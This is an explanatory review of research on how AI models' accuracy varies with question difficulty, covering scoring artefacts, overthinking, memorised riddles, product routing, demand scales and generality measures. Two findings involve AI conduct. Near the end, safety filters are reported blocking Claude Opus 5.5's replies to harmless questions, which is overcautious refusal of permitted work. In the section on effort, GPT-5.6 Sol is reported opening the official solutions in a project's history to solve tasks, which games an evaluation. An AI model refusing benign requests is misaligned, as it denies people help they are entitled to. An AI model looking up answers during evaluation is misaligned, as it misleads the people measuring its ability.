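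Scoring can also make harder questions look easier. The Colombian benchmark included 55 open-ended questions that asked for a full analysis of a legal problem. All 15 models scored higher on these than on the short-answer questions, with averages of 0.475 and 0.364. Manrique and colleagues think length is the likely reason, because a longer answer gives the automatic judge more correct statements to credit. The open-ended answers averaged 308 words and the short ones 91. Average length also varied between models, from 72 to 150 words, and the models that wrote more scored higher. Stronger models tend to write more, so length may not explain all of this. But if scoring favors longer answers, a model that writes at length only when a question is hard could produce a rising curve without being any better at hard questions.

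To test for this, researchers can score the same answers under two reasonable rules and see whether the curves still diverge. They can also have someone who doesn't know which model wrote each answer read a sample of those marked wrong in each bin. If a larger share of one model's "wrong" answers in the hard bin turns out to be right than of the other's, at least part of the divergence comes from the scoring.

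## Explanations that lie in the models

If one model's accuracy still rises with difficulty while another's falls after researchers have balanced the topics, corrected the answer key and checked the scoring, the cause probably lies in the models. Long reasoning may help a model answer hard questions but lead it to wrong answers on easy ones. The hard questions may resemble the model's training text more closely than the easy ones do. Or the model may get questions wrong because it treats them as easy.

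### Reasoning effort

Zhang and colleagues attributed two reasoning models' low scores on simpler ophthalmology questions to overthinking. A model overthinks when it keeps reasoning after reaching the right answer, or when it complicates a simple question until its answer is wrong. *Towards a Mechanistic Understanding of Large Reasoning Models* (2026), a survey, reports that accuracy first rises and then falls as reasoning gets longer, and that models tend to write too much on simple problems.

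The best answer length seems to depend on difficulty. In *When More Thinking Hurts* (2026), a test on maths problems at five levels of difficulty, the best budget was about 1,000 tokens (words or parts of words) at the easiest level and 7,500 at the hardest. A model that always wrote 7,500 tokens could therefore lose accuracy on easy problems, but the loss may be small. *To Think or Not to Think* (2026) compared shorter and longer answers to the same questions, and accuracy on easy questions dropped only slightly at the longest lengths. Length mattered most on questions that a model solved only some of the time.

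The most detailed comparison with human difficulty uses South Korea's college entrance exam. In *KCSAT-ML*, Park, Kim and Kim (2026) collected maths questions from 2014 to 2025. For 339 of them, a public education platform has published error rates based on hundreds of thousands of test takers. A question counts as easy if at most 50% missed it (148 questions), medium at 51% to 75% (113) and hard above that (78). The researchers removed the answer options to prevent guessing.

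Each model answered the questions twice, once told to give only the final answer and once allowed to reason first. Reasoning raised pooled accuracy from 46% to 83% on easy questions, from 33% to 70% on medium ones and from 25% to 59% on hard ones. Easy questions gained at least as much as hard ones, in both percentage points and odds.

The case for overthinking rests on a few exceptions. Park and colleagues looked at the 204 questions that fewer than 60% of people missed, and counted those that a model usually got right with little reasoning but usually got wrong with more. They found 11 for Qwen3-VL-32B, 7 for Qwen3-30B-A3B and 4 for GPT-OSS-120B. On one of these questions, GPT-OSS-120B gave the correct answer, 4, after 576 tokens, but with more reasoning it answered 4√13 or 16 in all five attempts.

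For the two Qwen models, though, the run with more reasoning used a separately trained version of the model. When the researchers used the same version for both runs, they found 3 such questions for each Qwen model, 4 for GPT-OSS-120B and 2 for Claude Sonnet 4. Each count is 1% to 2% of the easier questions and leaves out those where more reasoning changed the answer from wrong to right.

At least 93% of people missed each of the 23 hardest questions. Qwen3-VL-32B solved none of them when it had to answer immediately, but the same version solved nine when it could reason first. A model a quarter of its size solved six when it could reason. Park and colleagues call the smaller model's six-to-zero lead "anti-scaling", but only the smaller model was reasoning in that comparison. When both could reason, the larger model solved more.

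### A measure of where reasoning helps

Park and colleagues also propose a measure called Difficulty-aligned Reasoning Gain, or DRG. For each bin, they find the share of questions on which the model fails more often than people do. Call this share S. Then:

DRG = (S on hard questions without reasoning − S on hard questions with it) − (S on easy questions without reasoning − S on easy questions with it)

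If reasoning cuts S from 90% to 40% on hard questions and from 80% to 50% on easy ones, DRG is 50 − 30, or +20 points. A positive value means reasoning removed more of the model's shortfall against people on hard questions than on easy ones.

GPT-5 and GPT-5.1 have nearly the same accuracy at their highest effort (94.1% and 93.2%), but their DRG values are −4 and +18. Across 22 model families, the correlation between DRG and accuracy was only 0.34. The researchers conclude that models with the same score can fail on opposite kinds of question. DRG alone can't show this, because it measures the change from before reasoning to after. Two models that make the same mistakes after reasoning will have different DRG values if they made different mistakes before it.

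The study also sorts models into three groups, using a straight line fitted to each model's error rate against the human one:

- **No reasoning:** weak models that answer at once fail on nearly everything, so the line is high and fairly flat.
- **Human-aligned:** weak models that reason, and strong ones that don't, fail more often as people do, with a slope closer to 1.
- **Below-cohort:** strong models that reason rarely fail, so the line is low and fairly flat.

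Reasoning steepened the line for the small Qwen3-VL-2B, from a slope of 0.44 to 0.88, and flattened it for GPT-5.1, from 0.74 to 0.14. Logistic curves flatten near 0% and 100%, so reasoning could have raised both models' ability in the same way and still made one curve steeper and the other flatter. The exact coefficients also need checking, because the published line for Gemini 3 Pro with reasoning gives an error rate below zero at every difficulty.

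### Does more effort spoil easy questions?

Other recent experiments give little support to overthinking as a general rule. Kelly and colleagues found that, on easy questions, higher effort helped most of their models and made no clear difference to the others. In *The Dog the Cat Chased Stumped the Model* (2025), models answered questions about sentences with nested clauses. For the implausible sentences with the most complex structure, reasoning raised Claude's accuracy by 49 points on easy questions and 45 points on hard ones.

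Reasoning can also lower accuracy on questions that aren't easy. *To Think or Not To Think, That is The Question* (2026) tested models on what characters in a story know or believe. More reasoning effort made no significant difference on the simpler tests but lowered accuracy on the complex ones. *Free Energy Heuristics* (2026) tested whether models could recognise questions with no determinate answer. They did so 77.1% of the time when they answered directly and 62.1% of the time when told to reason longest. On ordinary questions, reasoning changed accuracy by less than 2 points. A set of questions labelled easy could therefore appear to show overthinking if many of them were ambiguous.

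Chance can also make it look as if extra reasoning spoils answers. Sun, Kwon and colleagues (2026), in *What Effort Level Should I Choose?*, varied the effort setting while keeping the model and tasks fixed. When they raised GPT-5.6 Sol from "high" to "extra high" on 89 computing tasks, it solved five new tasks and lost eight. If the two settings were equally good, chance would produce a split at least this uneven more than half the time (p = 0.58). In a check with four runs per task, such losses were about as common as chance would predict. On tasks that every setting solved, the highest effort cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest, so extra reasoning on easy tasks may waste money more often than it spoils answers.

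Higher effort can improve one model's accuracy and reduce another's. *CaveBench* (2026) tested two models on 200 six-step questions about physical apparatus. Higher effort raised Sol's share of fully correct answers from 59.5% to 74.0% and lowered Gemini's from 15.5% to 8.0%. The questions were the same at both settings, so neither their topic nor their place in the training data can explain these changes.

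To test whether overthinking causes a rising curve, researchers can run the same version of a model at several effort settings, with several attempts per question. If overthinking is the cause, accuracy on easy questions should go up at low effort. If the curve keeps its shape, they need another explanation.

### When the product sets the effort

Someone who types questions into a chatbot may not control how much reasoning effort the model uses. Willison, a software developer who writes about AI, quotes OpenAI's description of GPT-5.1 Auto, which sent each query to "the model best suited for it". Some questions went to a fast model called Instant and others to a slower one called Thinking.

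OpenAI has repeatedly changed how ChatGPT switches between models. According to Croma's *ChatGPT Free and Go tiers now use the fastest models by default*, it ended automatic switching for free users and subscribers to its cheapest plan when they moved to GPT-5.2 Instant. The Decoder reported that a later redesign moved the switch into a settings menu. A user who picked GPT-5.5 Instant could still get an answer from the Thinking model, and OpenAI warned that ChatGPT might not show this when the reasoning was brief. AI Toolbox's *ChatGPT Models Explained* gives October 14, 2026 as GPT-5.5's retirement date in ChatGPT. OpenAI says ChatGPT's voice feature has been able to use GPT-5.6 or GPT-6 Astra for harder questions since September 2026.

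Routing can produce a rising curve from two falling ones. In this invented example, the product sends 10% of easy questions and 95% of hard ones to the slow model:

| Invented data | Easy | Hard |
|---|---|---|
| Fast model | 90% | 60% |
| Slow model | 97% | 94% |
| Product that switches between them | 90.7% | 92.3% |

A chatbot that switches between two models can do better on hard questions than on easy ones, even if both models do worse on hard questions, because the stronger model answers most of the hard ones. Researchers can avoid this by turning switching off, or by using a developer interface that lets them choose the model and set the effort. If a study reports only that it tested "ChatGPT", readers can't rule out switching as an explanation for the results.

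### Training exposure

A question that most people find hard may be easy for a model trained on text that contains the answer. Famous riddles are the clearest case. In *The Riddle Riddle*, Fascendini, McGregor and colleagues (2026) took 30 riddles from the internet and changed a few words in each to remove the trick. In one original, a cowboy rides into town on Friday, stays three days and leaves on Friday, because Friday is his horse. In the altered version he leaves on Monday, and the answer is just that Monday is three days after Friday.

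| | Altered riddles | Genuine riddles |
|---|---|---|
| 100 people | 80.5% | 50.5% |
| Nine models | 50.7% | 84.9% |

If the riddles were sorted by how well people did on them, the altered ones would be the easy bin and the genuine ones the hard bin. The models' accuracy would then rise by 34 points from the easy bin to the hard one. Overthinking in a reasoning mode can't explain this rise, because the researchers collected every answer with such modes off.

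They also checked for memorisation by giving each model the first 40% of a riddle and asking it to continue word for word. Some models reproduced up to 43% of the riddles almost exactly. Greater memorisation of a riddle was associated with higher odds of solving it (1.43 times) but lower odds of solving the altered version (0.76 times). A model that was simply better at riddles should have done better on both.

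People mostly gave the plain answer to the same questions, even though the wording can suggest a trick. One question, for example, asks "How is that possible?" about a man who arrives on Friday and leaves on Monday. The models also differed from one another, and Gemini 3.1 Pro lost the least accuracy on the altered versions.

*Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* includes a control for a puzzle's resemblance to a famous one. One famous puzzle has 13 purple, 15 yellow and 17 maroon chameleons. When two of different colours meet, both turn the third colour. The puzzle asks whether all of them can end up the same colour, and they can't. Changing the 13 to 15 makes the puzzle trivial, because the purple and yellow chameleons can pair off and all turn maroon. The researchers also put such trivial puzzles in new settings, in this case replacing the chameleons with supporters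 of three football clubs. Every model did better on these versions than on the ones that resembled the famous originals, so the models could often follow the simple logic, and the resemblance caused errors.

*PHANTOM RECALL* (2025) reports a similar failure with 25 well-known logic puzzles and 149 altered versions. Eleven models were nearly perfect on the originals but did significantly worse than people on the altered ones.

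Exposure may also explain why models solve some long problems and fail shorter ones. In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), the Apple study of reasoning models on puzzles, models didn't begin to fail on the Tower of Hanoi until the solution took 255 moves, but they failed on a river-crossing puzzle that takes 11. The researchers note that no one can say which puzzle is harder for a model without knowing its training data. Critics have found faults in the study, including puzzles with no solution, so it is weaker evidence than the altered riddles.

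Famous riddles are an extreme case of memorisation, and exam questions show less sign of it. GPT-5's training data ended around September 2024, before the last of the Korean exams, and Park and colleagues found no drop in its accuracy on that exam. Each year's exam supplies only about 28 of the 339 questions, however, so a modest drop could have gone unnoticed. *Thinking effort aligns between humans and reasoning models in abductive reasoning* (2026) reports that models and people tended to fail the same items among 160 reasoning problems, with a correlation of 0.67, and argues that models would have scored close to 100% if they had memorised the items. This argument is stronger against wholesale memorisation than against partial exposure to the items.

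Newer models still sometimes answer the familiar version of a question, but this explains few of their errors on easy questions. Kelly and colleagues wrote new questions for their test and sorted the wrong answers by cause. In about 8% of the wrong answers, the model had solved a well-known puzzle or accepted a false premise and missed the changed detail. Errors in reading images made up 73%.

Rewriting the questions in every bin with new settings but the same logic tests whether exposure explains a rising curve. If the curve rises because the hard questions are familiar, accuracy on them should drop. If it rises because the easy questions look like famous ones, accuracy on the easy questions should go up.

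### Questions that models rate as easy

The graduate economics exam in *Wrong and More Confident* gives the best evidence that models are easiest to mislead on problems they treat as simple. The exam has 60 unpublished problems, each in a clean version and a version with a red herring, a passage of about 37 words that looks relevant but doesn't affect the answer. Thirty-eight models answered both versions five times, with and without a request to explain, producing 45,402 scored answers. The red herring lowered accuracy by about 12 points, and 37 of the 38 models did worse with it.

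In separate conversations, the models rated the difficulty of each clean problem from 1 to 10 without solving it. The table groups the results by those ratings:

| Model's own rating | Clean | With red herring | Points lost | Share of correct answers lost | Never solved when clean |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easiest quarter | 66.6% | 49.0% | 17.6 | 26% | 14% |
| Second quarter | 67.7% | 53.4% | 14.3 | 21% | 13% |
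| Third quarter | 59.4% | 49.1% | 10.2 | 17% | 20% |
| Hardest quarter | 38.1% | 32.0% | 6.1 | 16% | 42% |

The loss was nearly three times as large on the problems rated easiest as on those rated hardest. Part of this gap arises because a red herring can't lower a model's accuracy on a problem the model never solves, and the hardest quarter has the most of these problems. In the full data, each extra point of rated difficulty reduced the loss by 1.8 percentage points. Without the cases that a model never solved, the figure falls to 1.35 and is no longer statistically significant at the usual threshold. Without the cases that a model solved less than half the time, it falls to 0.9.

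The red herring lowered accuracy by 11.4 points in models that reason by default and by 13.9 points in models with no reasoning mode, a difference well within chance. It had no clear effect on how much the models wrote, and they answered about 12% faster with it. Overthinking is therefore an unlikely cause of these errors.

The experiment shows that red herrings cause errors, but not that believing a problem is easy makes the effect worse, because the researcher added the red herrings but only recorded the models' ratings of difficulty. Problems that a model rates as easy may resemble common textbook exercises, and a stray passage might then prompt the wrong textbook method. In that case, the underlying cause would be the model's exposure to such exercises in training.

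Another reason for doubt is that, as in the rating tests described earlier, the models' ratings correlated only weakly with their accuracy (−0.185). Reasoning models were also no better than other models at ranking questions by difficulty in *The Self-Execution Benchmark* (2025).

Models may not use such judgements to plan their work either. *Thinking Hard, Not Smart* (2026) gave models exams of 5 to 20 questions with a limited budget for reasoning. The models used more tokens on harder questions, but this link weakened as the budget tightened, when planning would have mattered most. The paper concludes that models write more once they are stuck on a difficult question, and don't set effort aside for it in advance.

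Lugoloobi and Russell came closer to changing the model's judgement of difficulty. They shifted the activations of a small maths model, Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B, in the direction that represents "easy". Accuracy rose and the answers became shorter, largely because the model stopped repeating itself. If treating a problem as easy caused mistakes, accuracy should have fallen. This result comes from one small model prone to repetition, so it may not apply to leading chatbots.

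A simpler experiment would keep the question unchanged and add a line saying either that most people get it right or that most get it wrong. Researchers would need to keep the length of the reasoning roughly constant, because warning the model that most people get the question wrong might also make it write more. If the model makes errors because it underestimates how hard questions are, the warning should help most on questions that it rates as easy, especially those with misleading details.

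### Why the curve fits every explanation

Take an invented model that gets 70% of easy questions and 80% of hard ones right. Each of these accounts produces exactly that curve:

- **Overthinking:** with little reasoning, the model would get 90% of easy questions and 50% of hard ones right. Long reasoning costs it 20 points on the easy ones and adds 30 on the hard ones.
- **Exposure:** the model gets 70% of easy questions right but only 50% of unfamiliar hard ones. It has seen 60% of the hard questions before and gets all of those right.
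- **Misjudged ease:** the model gets 90% of plain easy questions right, but 40% of the easy questions contain a misleading detail, and it gets only 40% of those right. It treats hard questions with more care and gets 80% right whether or not they contain such details.

The accounts differ only in what happens when researchers change something. The table gives accuracy on easy and then hard questions, assuming that only one cause is at work:

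| Change | Overthinking | Exposure | Misjudged ease |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 70%, 80% | 70%, 80% | 70%, 80% |
| Little reasoning | 90%, 50% | 70%, 80% | 70%, 80% |
| New settings, same logic | 70%, 80% | 70%, 50% | 70%, 80% |
| Misleading details removed | 70%, 80% | 70%, 80% | 90%, 80% |

These explanations probably overlap in real models. A model may judge a question easy because it resembles a famous puzzle and then give the memorised answer, which would combine exposure with misjudged ease. A model's long reasoning can also follow the steps of a memorised solution. *Frontier LLMs Still Struggle with Simple Reasoning Tasks* describes models doing this on the trivial puzzles and calls it a form of overthinking.

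Effort can also change how much a model benefits from available answers. On one set of software tasks, Sun and colleagues found that GPT-5.6 Sol opened the official solution in the project's history on 15.9% of tasks at low effort and 75.0% at extra high. When they removed the history and restricted internet access, its success rate at extra high effort fell from 77.3% to 59.1%. A researcher who varied only effort could have credited reasoning with gains that came partly from looking up the answer. Experiments therefore need to vary both effort and access to familiar answers, by testing each effort setting on both the original and the rewritten questions.

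## What difficulty curves say about a model's capabilities

If two models' difficulty curves still cross after researchers have ruled out chance, balanced the topics and checked the scoring, one model does better on that test's hard questions. The curves don't show which ability makes the difference, because a question can be hard if it needs a rare fact, a long chain of reasoning or a close look at a picture. Naming an obscure enzyme, solving a twelve-step timetable puzzle and counting the keys on a crowded ring all get the same difficulty label if 60% of people get each one wrong.

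A capability profile gives a model's level on each of several abilities instead of one overall score. A single difficulty curve can't provide such a profile, because its difficulty axis combines different demands, and a model may meet some of them much better than others.

### How one demand can make two curves cross

In an invented example, model A has an ability of 4.5 in knowledge and 3 in reasoning, and model B has 3 in knowledge and 4 in reasoning. A model answers correctly only if it meets both the knowledge and reasoning demands of a question, so its chance of success is the product of two logistic curves, each with a slope of 2 here.

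| Invented data | Knowledge needed | Reasoning needed | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy questions | 2 | 1 | 98% | 88% |
| Hard because of reasoning | 2 | 4 | 12% | 44% |
| Hard because of knowledge | 4 | 1 | 72% | 12% |

If a test's hard questions need more reasoning, the curves cross and B looks better at difficult work. If they need more knowledge instead, A leads throughout, and its lead grows from 10 points to 60. If the hard questions are a mix of both kinds, the curves cross only when more than about 65% of them are hard because of the reasoning they need.

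To solve this problem, researchers would have to rate what each question demands. Balancing the topics would not solve it, because even if every question in the table were about heart disease, some could ask for a rare drug interaction and others for a long calculation from common facts.

### Rating questions on separate scales

*General Scales* (Zhou and colleagues, first released in 2025 and published in *Nature* in 2026) replaces the single difficulty axis with 18 demand scales. Eleven cover general abilities, such as logical reasoning, verbal comprehension and working out what other people believe. Five cover areas of knowledge. The other two measure how unusual a question is and how much work it takes, because a model may have memorised a common question or may make a mistake in a long one.

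Each scale runs from 0, for no demand, to 5 or more. As a rule of thumb, about one person in ten should be able to solve a level 2 question, one in 100 a level 3 question and one in 1,000 a level 4 question. The researchers have not calibrated these proportions, and one of their examples fits them badly. In this puzzle, Sally puts a marble in a basket, and Anne moves it while Sally is away. The researchers suggest that asking where Sally will look for the marble may be level 4 on the scale for understanding other minds, yet most schoolchildren can answer it.

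GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks, using a written description of each level with three examples. Five of the researchers also rated a sample, and GPT-4o's ratings agreed well with their consensus (0.86 on average, on an index where 0.7 counts as good). This is consistent with the earlier evidence that models are poor at predicting difficulty, because GPT-4o had detailed instructions and the researchers compared its ratings with their own judgement, not with how many people answered each question correctly.

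To draw a model's curve for one scale, the researchers select questions whose demand on that scale is at least as high as on any other. For example, they keep a question at level 4 for natural science only if none of its other demands exceeds 4. They then fit a logistic curve to the model's accuracy at each level. The fit includes an artificial point at level 20 with zero accuracy, which carries half the total weight. The fitted curve therefore eventually falls even if the model's measured accuracy rises, so the raw accuracies are a better place to look for a rise.

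A model's ability is the area under its fitted curve, which is close to the difficulty level at which it succeeds half the time. Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, for example, has an ability of 4.3 for natural science. The abilities are not fully separate. A level 4 science question may also need level 4 reasoning, so weak reasoning can lower a model's measured knowledge.

Repeating this for every scale gives the capability profile. Among the study's 15 models, all old now, larger models had higher abilities on the knowledge scales, while models trained to reason at length did better on logic, quantities and picking out relevant information. Zhou and colleagues report nearly equal overall scores for Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct (68.3%), a very large model without this training, and a small 14-billion-parameter model distilled from DeepSeek-R1 (69.8%), which had it. The curves for these two models could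 easily cross, like the ones in the invented example.

A profile can also explain why the distilled model got similar scores on two different tests. It scored 61.8% on the easier half of a set of olympiad maths problems and 59.1% on GPQA, a set of graduate science questions. GPQA needs less reasoning than the maths problems but far more scientific knowledge. On the harder olympiad problems, which need more reasoning, the model scored 13.3%.

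Questions in many benchmarks vary in demands that the designers didn't intend. In a Chinese civil service exam that is supposed to measure logical reasoning, the questions varied most in how much knowledge of applied and social science they required. Splitting them into easy and hard might therefore sort them mainly by knowledge.

### Predicting success on new questions

If the scales capture what makes questions hard, they should help predict which new questions a model will get right. For each model, the researchers trained a random forest, a program that averages many decision trees, to estimate the model's chance of answering a question correctly from the question's 18 demand ratings and a measure of how hard its answer is to guess.

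They scored the predictions by pairing a question the model got right with one it got wrong and checking which had the higher predicted chance of success. Random guessing would put the correctly answered question higher 50% of the time.

| Questions held out of training | Demand ratings | Fine-tuned language model |
|---|---|---|
| Random questions from familiar tasks | 84% | 84% |
| Whole tasks | 81% | 79% |

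The language model in the last column learned to predict success from the full text of each question. When the researchers held out whole benchmarks, the demand ratings still ranked the correctly answered question higher 75% of the time, while the language model's predictions got much worse. The ratings therefore seem to capture something that also applies to unfamiliar tests.

This result is less impressive for exam questions for two reasons. First, GPT-4o scored 98.9% on one benchmark in the collection and 27.2% on another, so part of the success may come from telling easy tasks from hard ones, which doesn't help within a single exam. Second, the random forest used the demand ratings and not the model's ability profile, so its accuracy is better evidence for the scales than for the single ability score on each scale.

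### Measuring how success is spread over difficulty

Another proposal keeps one difficulty axis but uses the whole curve. Hernández-Orallo, Loe and colleagues (2021), in *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence*, call a system general if it can do nearly everything up to some level of difficulty. They define its capability, C, as the area under its difficulty curve. Generality is one divided by the spread:

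spread = √(2M − C²)

M is the area under a second curve, in which each accuracy is multiplied by its difficulty. Successes on hard questions therefore add more to M than successes on easy ones. In this example, three invented models have the same capability on a scale from 0 to 10:

| Invented model | C | M | Spread | Normalised generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always right up to 6, always wrong above | 6 | 18 | 0 | 1 |
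| Right 60% of the time at every level | 6 | 30 | 4.9 | 0 |
| Always wrong up to 4, always right above | 6 | 42 | 6.9 | −1 |

The last column rescales generality to run from −1 to 1. A flat curve scores 0, and a rising curve scores below 0.

People can have rising curves too. The researchers gave 496 people 23 mazes each, and 13% of them had negative generality, which means they tended to do worse on the easier mazes. With so few mazes, some of these results must be due to luck. On a test that asked for the next or missing letter in a series, simple programs that looked for regular steps through the alphabet solved some hard series but missed easy ones with other patterns. The programs had high capability but lower generality than most people.

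The researchers acknowledge that the measure depends heavily on the choice of difficulty scale. For 419 programs that classified iris flowers, the correlation between capability and generality was −0.32 with one scale and 0.11 with another.

A mixed difficulty axis can also make a perfectly consistent model look less general. Suppose a model solves every knowledge question up to level 6 and every reasoning question up to level 4, and fails everything above. On a test with equal numbers of both, its accuracy is 100% up to level 4, 50% between levels 4 and 6, and 0% above that. Its spread is 1, although it would be 0 on either type of question alone.

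Dhar, Oldenburg and Søgaard (2025), in *On the Measure of a Model*, argue that generality is the right thing to measure. They point out that two models with the same average can have very different curves, and they see no need to assume that a hidden quality called intelligence produces the scores. That argument is sound, but their formula fails to distinguish some very different curves. They define spread as the variation in difficulty around the average difficulty of a model's successes, which gives the first and last models in the table the same spread, even though one fails only hard questions and the other only easy ones.

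### Easy for people, hard for models

Human difficulty and model difficulty differ most on questions that nearly everyone can answer. Humanity's First Exam, Google researchers' test of elementary questions, has 136 families of four questions. Each family contains an original and three variants that change names, order or layout but need the same skill. Kelly and colleagues gave the models no tools and ran every question six times. They used the results to estimate the chance that a model would answer all four questions in a family correctly four times each, or 16 correct answers in a row.

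| Model | One try | At least one of four tries | All four tries | All 16 tries in a family |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 97.8% | 97.9% | 97.5% | 92.4% |
| Gemini 4 Carbon | 95.6% | 97.0% | 93.8% | 80.5% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 91.2% | 94.2% | 87.8% | 63.0% |
| GPT-6 Luna | 74.8% | 85.4% | 60.9% | 25.6% |

The five best models scored 96% to 98% on single tries but averaged 85.8% on the 16-try measure. Much of this drop comes from requiring repeated success, since a model with an independent 97% chance on every try would succeed 16 times in a row only 61% of the time. The real models did better because they tend to repeat both right and wrong answers.

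The researchers also compared the accuracy of people and models on different kinds of question. Across 19 subcategories, human and model accuracy had a correlation of −0.64, so models tended to do worse on the kinds of question that people did better on. People were least accurate on logical deduction, which models almost always got right. Models did poorly at counting objects and reading text in images, which people found among the easiest tasks.

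This correlation is less reliable than it looks. With only 19 subcategories, a rough 95% interval runs from −0.25 to −0.85. The human figures cover 315 candidate questions, while the model figures cover only the 136 that passed later checks. Human accuracy also varied little, from 76% on maths and symbol tasks to 84% on vision. People worked without calculators, and reviewers attributed nearly all the human errors to slips such as leaving out a letter.

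Part of the correlation could also come from keeping only questions that at least one model had failed. If models are good at logic and poor at vision, they may fail a logic question only when it is intricate, which makes it harder for people too, but fail a vision question even when the picture is very simple. The kept questions would then show a negative correlation between human and model difficulty even if the two were unrelated in everyday questions.

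Models did slightly worse on the questions that all four people solved than on those that only three solved (89% against 93%). The vision questions alone show a similar gap (81% against 88%), so the mix of categories doesn't explain it. But four raters, like the three on the Dutch puzzles, are too few to sort questions reliably by difficulty. If 90% of people can answer a question, exactly one of four raters will still miss it about 29% of the time. The two groups may hardly differ in difficulty, so the result is weak evidence that models do worse on easier questions.

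ActiveVision, from *An Exam for Active Observers* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026), is a more extreme case. Its 85 questions require people to keep looking back at an image, for example to follow a rope through a tangle or count separate loops. Three people averaged 96.1% and needed about half a minute per question. GPT-5.5 scored highest of six models from mid-2026, with 10.6%, and Claude Fable 5 scored 3.5%.

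Any label based on human results would mark these questions as easy. Suppose a test's easy bin held all 85 of them and 85 text questions that GPT-5.5 always got right. The model would score 55% on that bin, and if it scored 80% on a hard bin of only text questions, its curve would rise by 25 points. The rise would show that the model was poor at tracing and counting, but not whether it handled hard text questions better than easy ones.

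When the researchers looked at the counting tasks alone, they found that the models' counts fell further short as images contained more objects. Difficulty therefore had the expected effect within this one kind of task, even though ranking the whole set by human difficulty would have given the wrong order for models.

### Separate abilities or inconsistent execution

These results fit two explanations. The model may have separate abilities that develop unevenly, so it can be excellent at logic and poor at vision. Or it may have one broad ability that is good enough for all these questions but that it sometimes fails to use.

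Kelly and colleagues lean towards inconsistency as the explanation for models' failures. They argue that leading models rarely lack the underlying capability, because the top 12 solved 99.3% to 100% of the families at least once in 16 tries. That standard is very easy to meet. A model with a 30% chance of success on each try would meet it 99.7% of the time, and a model can meet it by solving one question in a family and never solving the other three.

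The better evidence comes from how failures are distributed within a family, which is four versions of the same question. A model that couldn't count should fail all four versions of a counting question, but failing one version only weakly predicted failing the others. Among the top 12 models, 61% to 85% of the families with any failure had failures on just one question, and the model solved the other three on every run.

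But many of these failures recur when the model retries the question. GPT-6.2 Astra's accuracy hardly changes whether it must answer a question correctly once in four tries or all four times, so nearly all its errors are on questions it gets wrong every time. The percentages imply about 11 such questions, spread over about ten families. GPT-6 Luna is much less consistent. Its accuracy falls from 85.4% when one correct answer is enough to 60.9% when all four must be correct. On average across the 18 models, repeated failure and run-to-run variation each account for about half of the shortfall.

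Different models also tend to fail the same versions of a question. In one family of spatial questions with four versions, 15 of the 18 models failed the same one. That version accounted for 78 failed runs, compared with 11 for the other three combined. Something about it must make it harder for models, although the researchers had checked that its logic matched the others. A category such as "spatial reasoning" may be too broad to capture what a question requires.

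The clearest evidence for separate abilities comes from changing the reasoning effort. When the researchers lowered Gemini 4 Carbon's effort from high to low, its 16-try score fell from 97.5% to 55.1% on maths and symbol tasks, but only from 69.9% to 66.8% on vision tasks. If carelessness caused most of its vision errors, more time to check should have raised its vision score by more.

ActiveVision supports the same conclusion. Raising GPT-5.5's effort from none to its highest setting multiplied the cost nearly a hundredfold but added only seven correct answers out of 85. Claude Fable 5 got three right on its own and 43 when it could write and run code to analyse the images. It could often work out the answer once a program had measured the image, which suggests that perception was its main obstacle. Even with code, it scored far below people, partly because it failed to detect errors in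 its code's analysis of the images.

The way models improve over time is weaker evidence that their capabilities develop unevenly. *COGGYM* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compared 50 models with people on 258 experiments about everyday reasoning, such as judging who is to blame for an accident. Newer models matched human judgements more closely, but progress was much slower than on maths and coding tests. But many of the experiments have no right answer, so a model can differ from people without being less capable.

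Models probably have a broad ability alongside the separate ones. GPT-6.2 Astra came first or tied for first in all four main categories of Humanity's First Exam, which would be surprising if progress in each were unrelated. Uneven profiles can also change quickly between versions. On vision tasks, the 16-try score rose from 30.5% for Claude Fable 5.1 to 62.4% for Fable 5.2, and from 73.9% for GPT-6 Astra to 90.2% for GPT-6.2 Astra.

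Some failures come from safety filters rather than missing ability or carelessness. Claude Opus 5.5 lost 4.4 points on the 16-try measure because filters blocked its replies to harmless questions.

The evidence suggests that separate abilities explain the gap between vision and text, while inconsistency causes many of the remaining errors, especially in weaker models. Researchers can distinguish these causes by repeating questions, testing close variants and rating each demand separately. The demand scales in *General Scales* cover only text so far, so they can't yet measure demands on visual perception, which accounts for about three quarters of the wrong answers on Humanity's First Exam.
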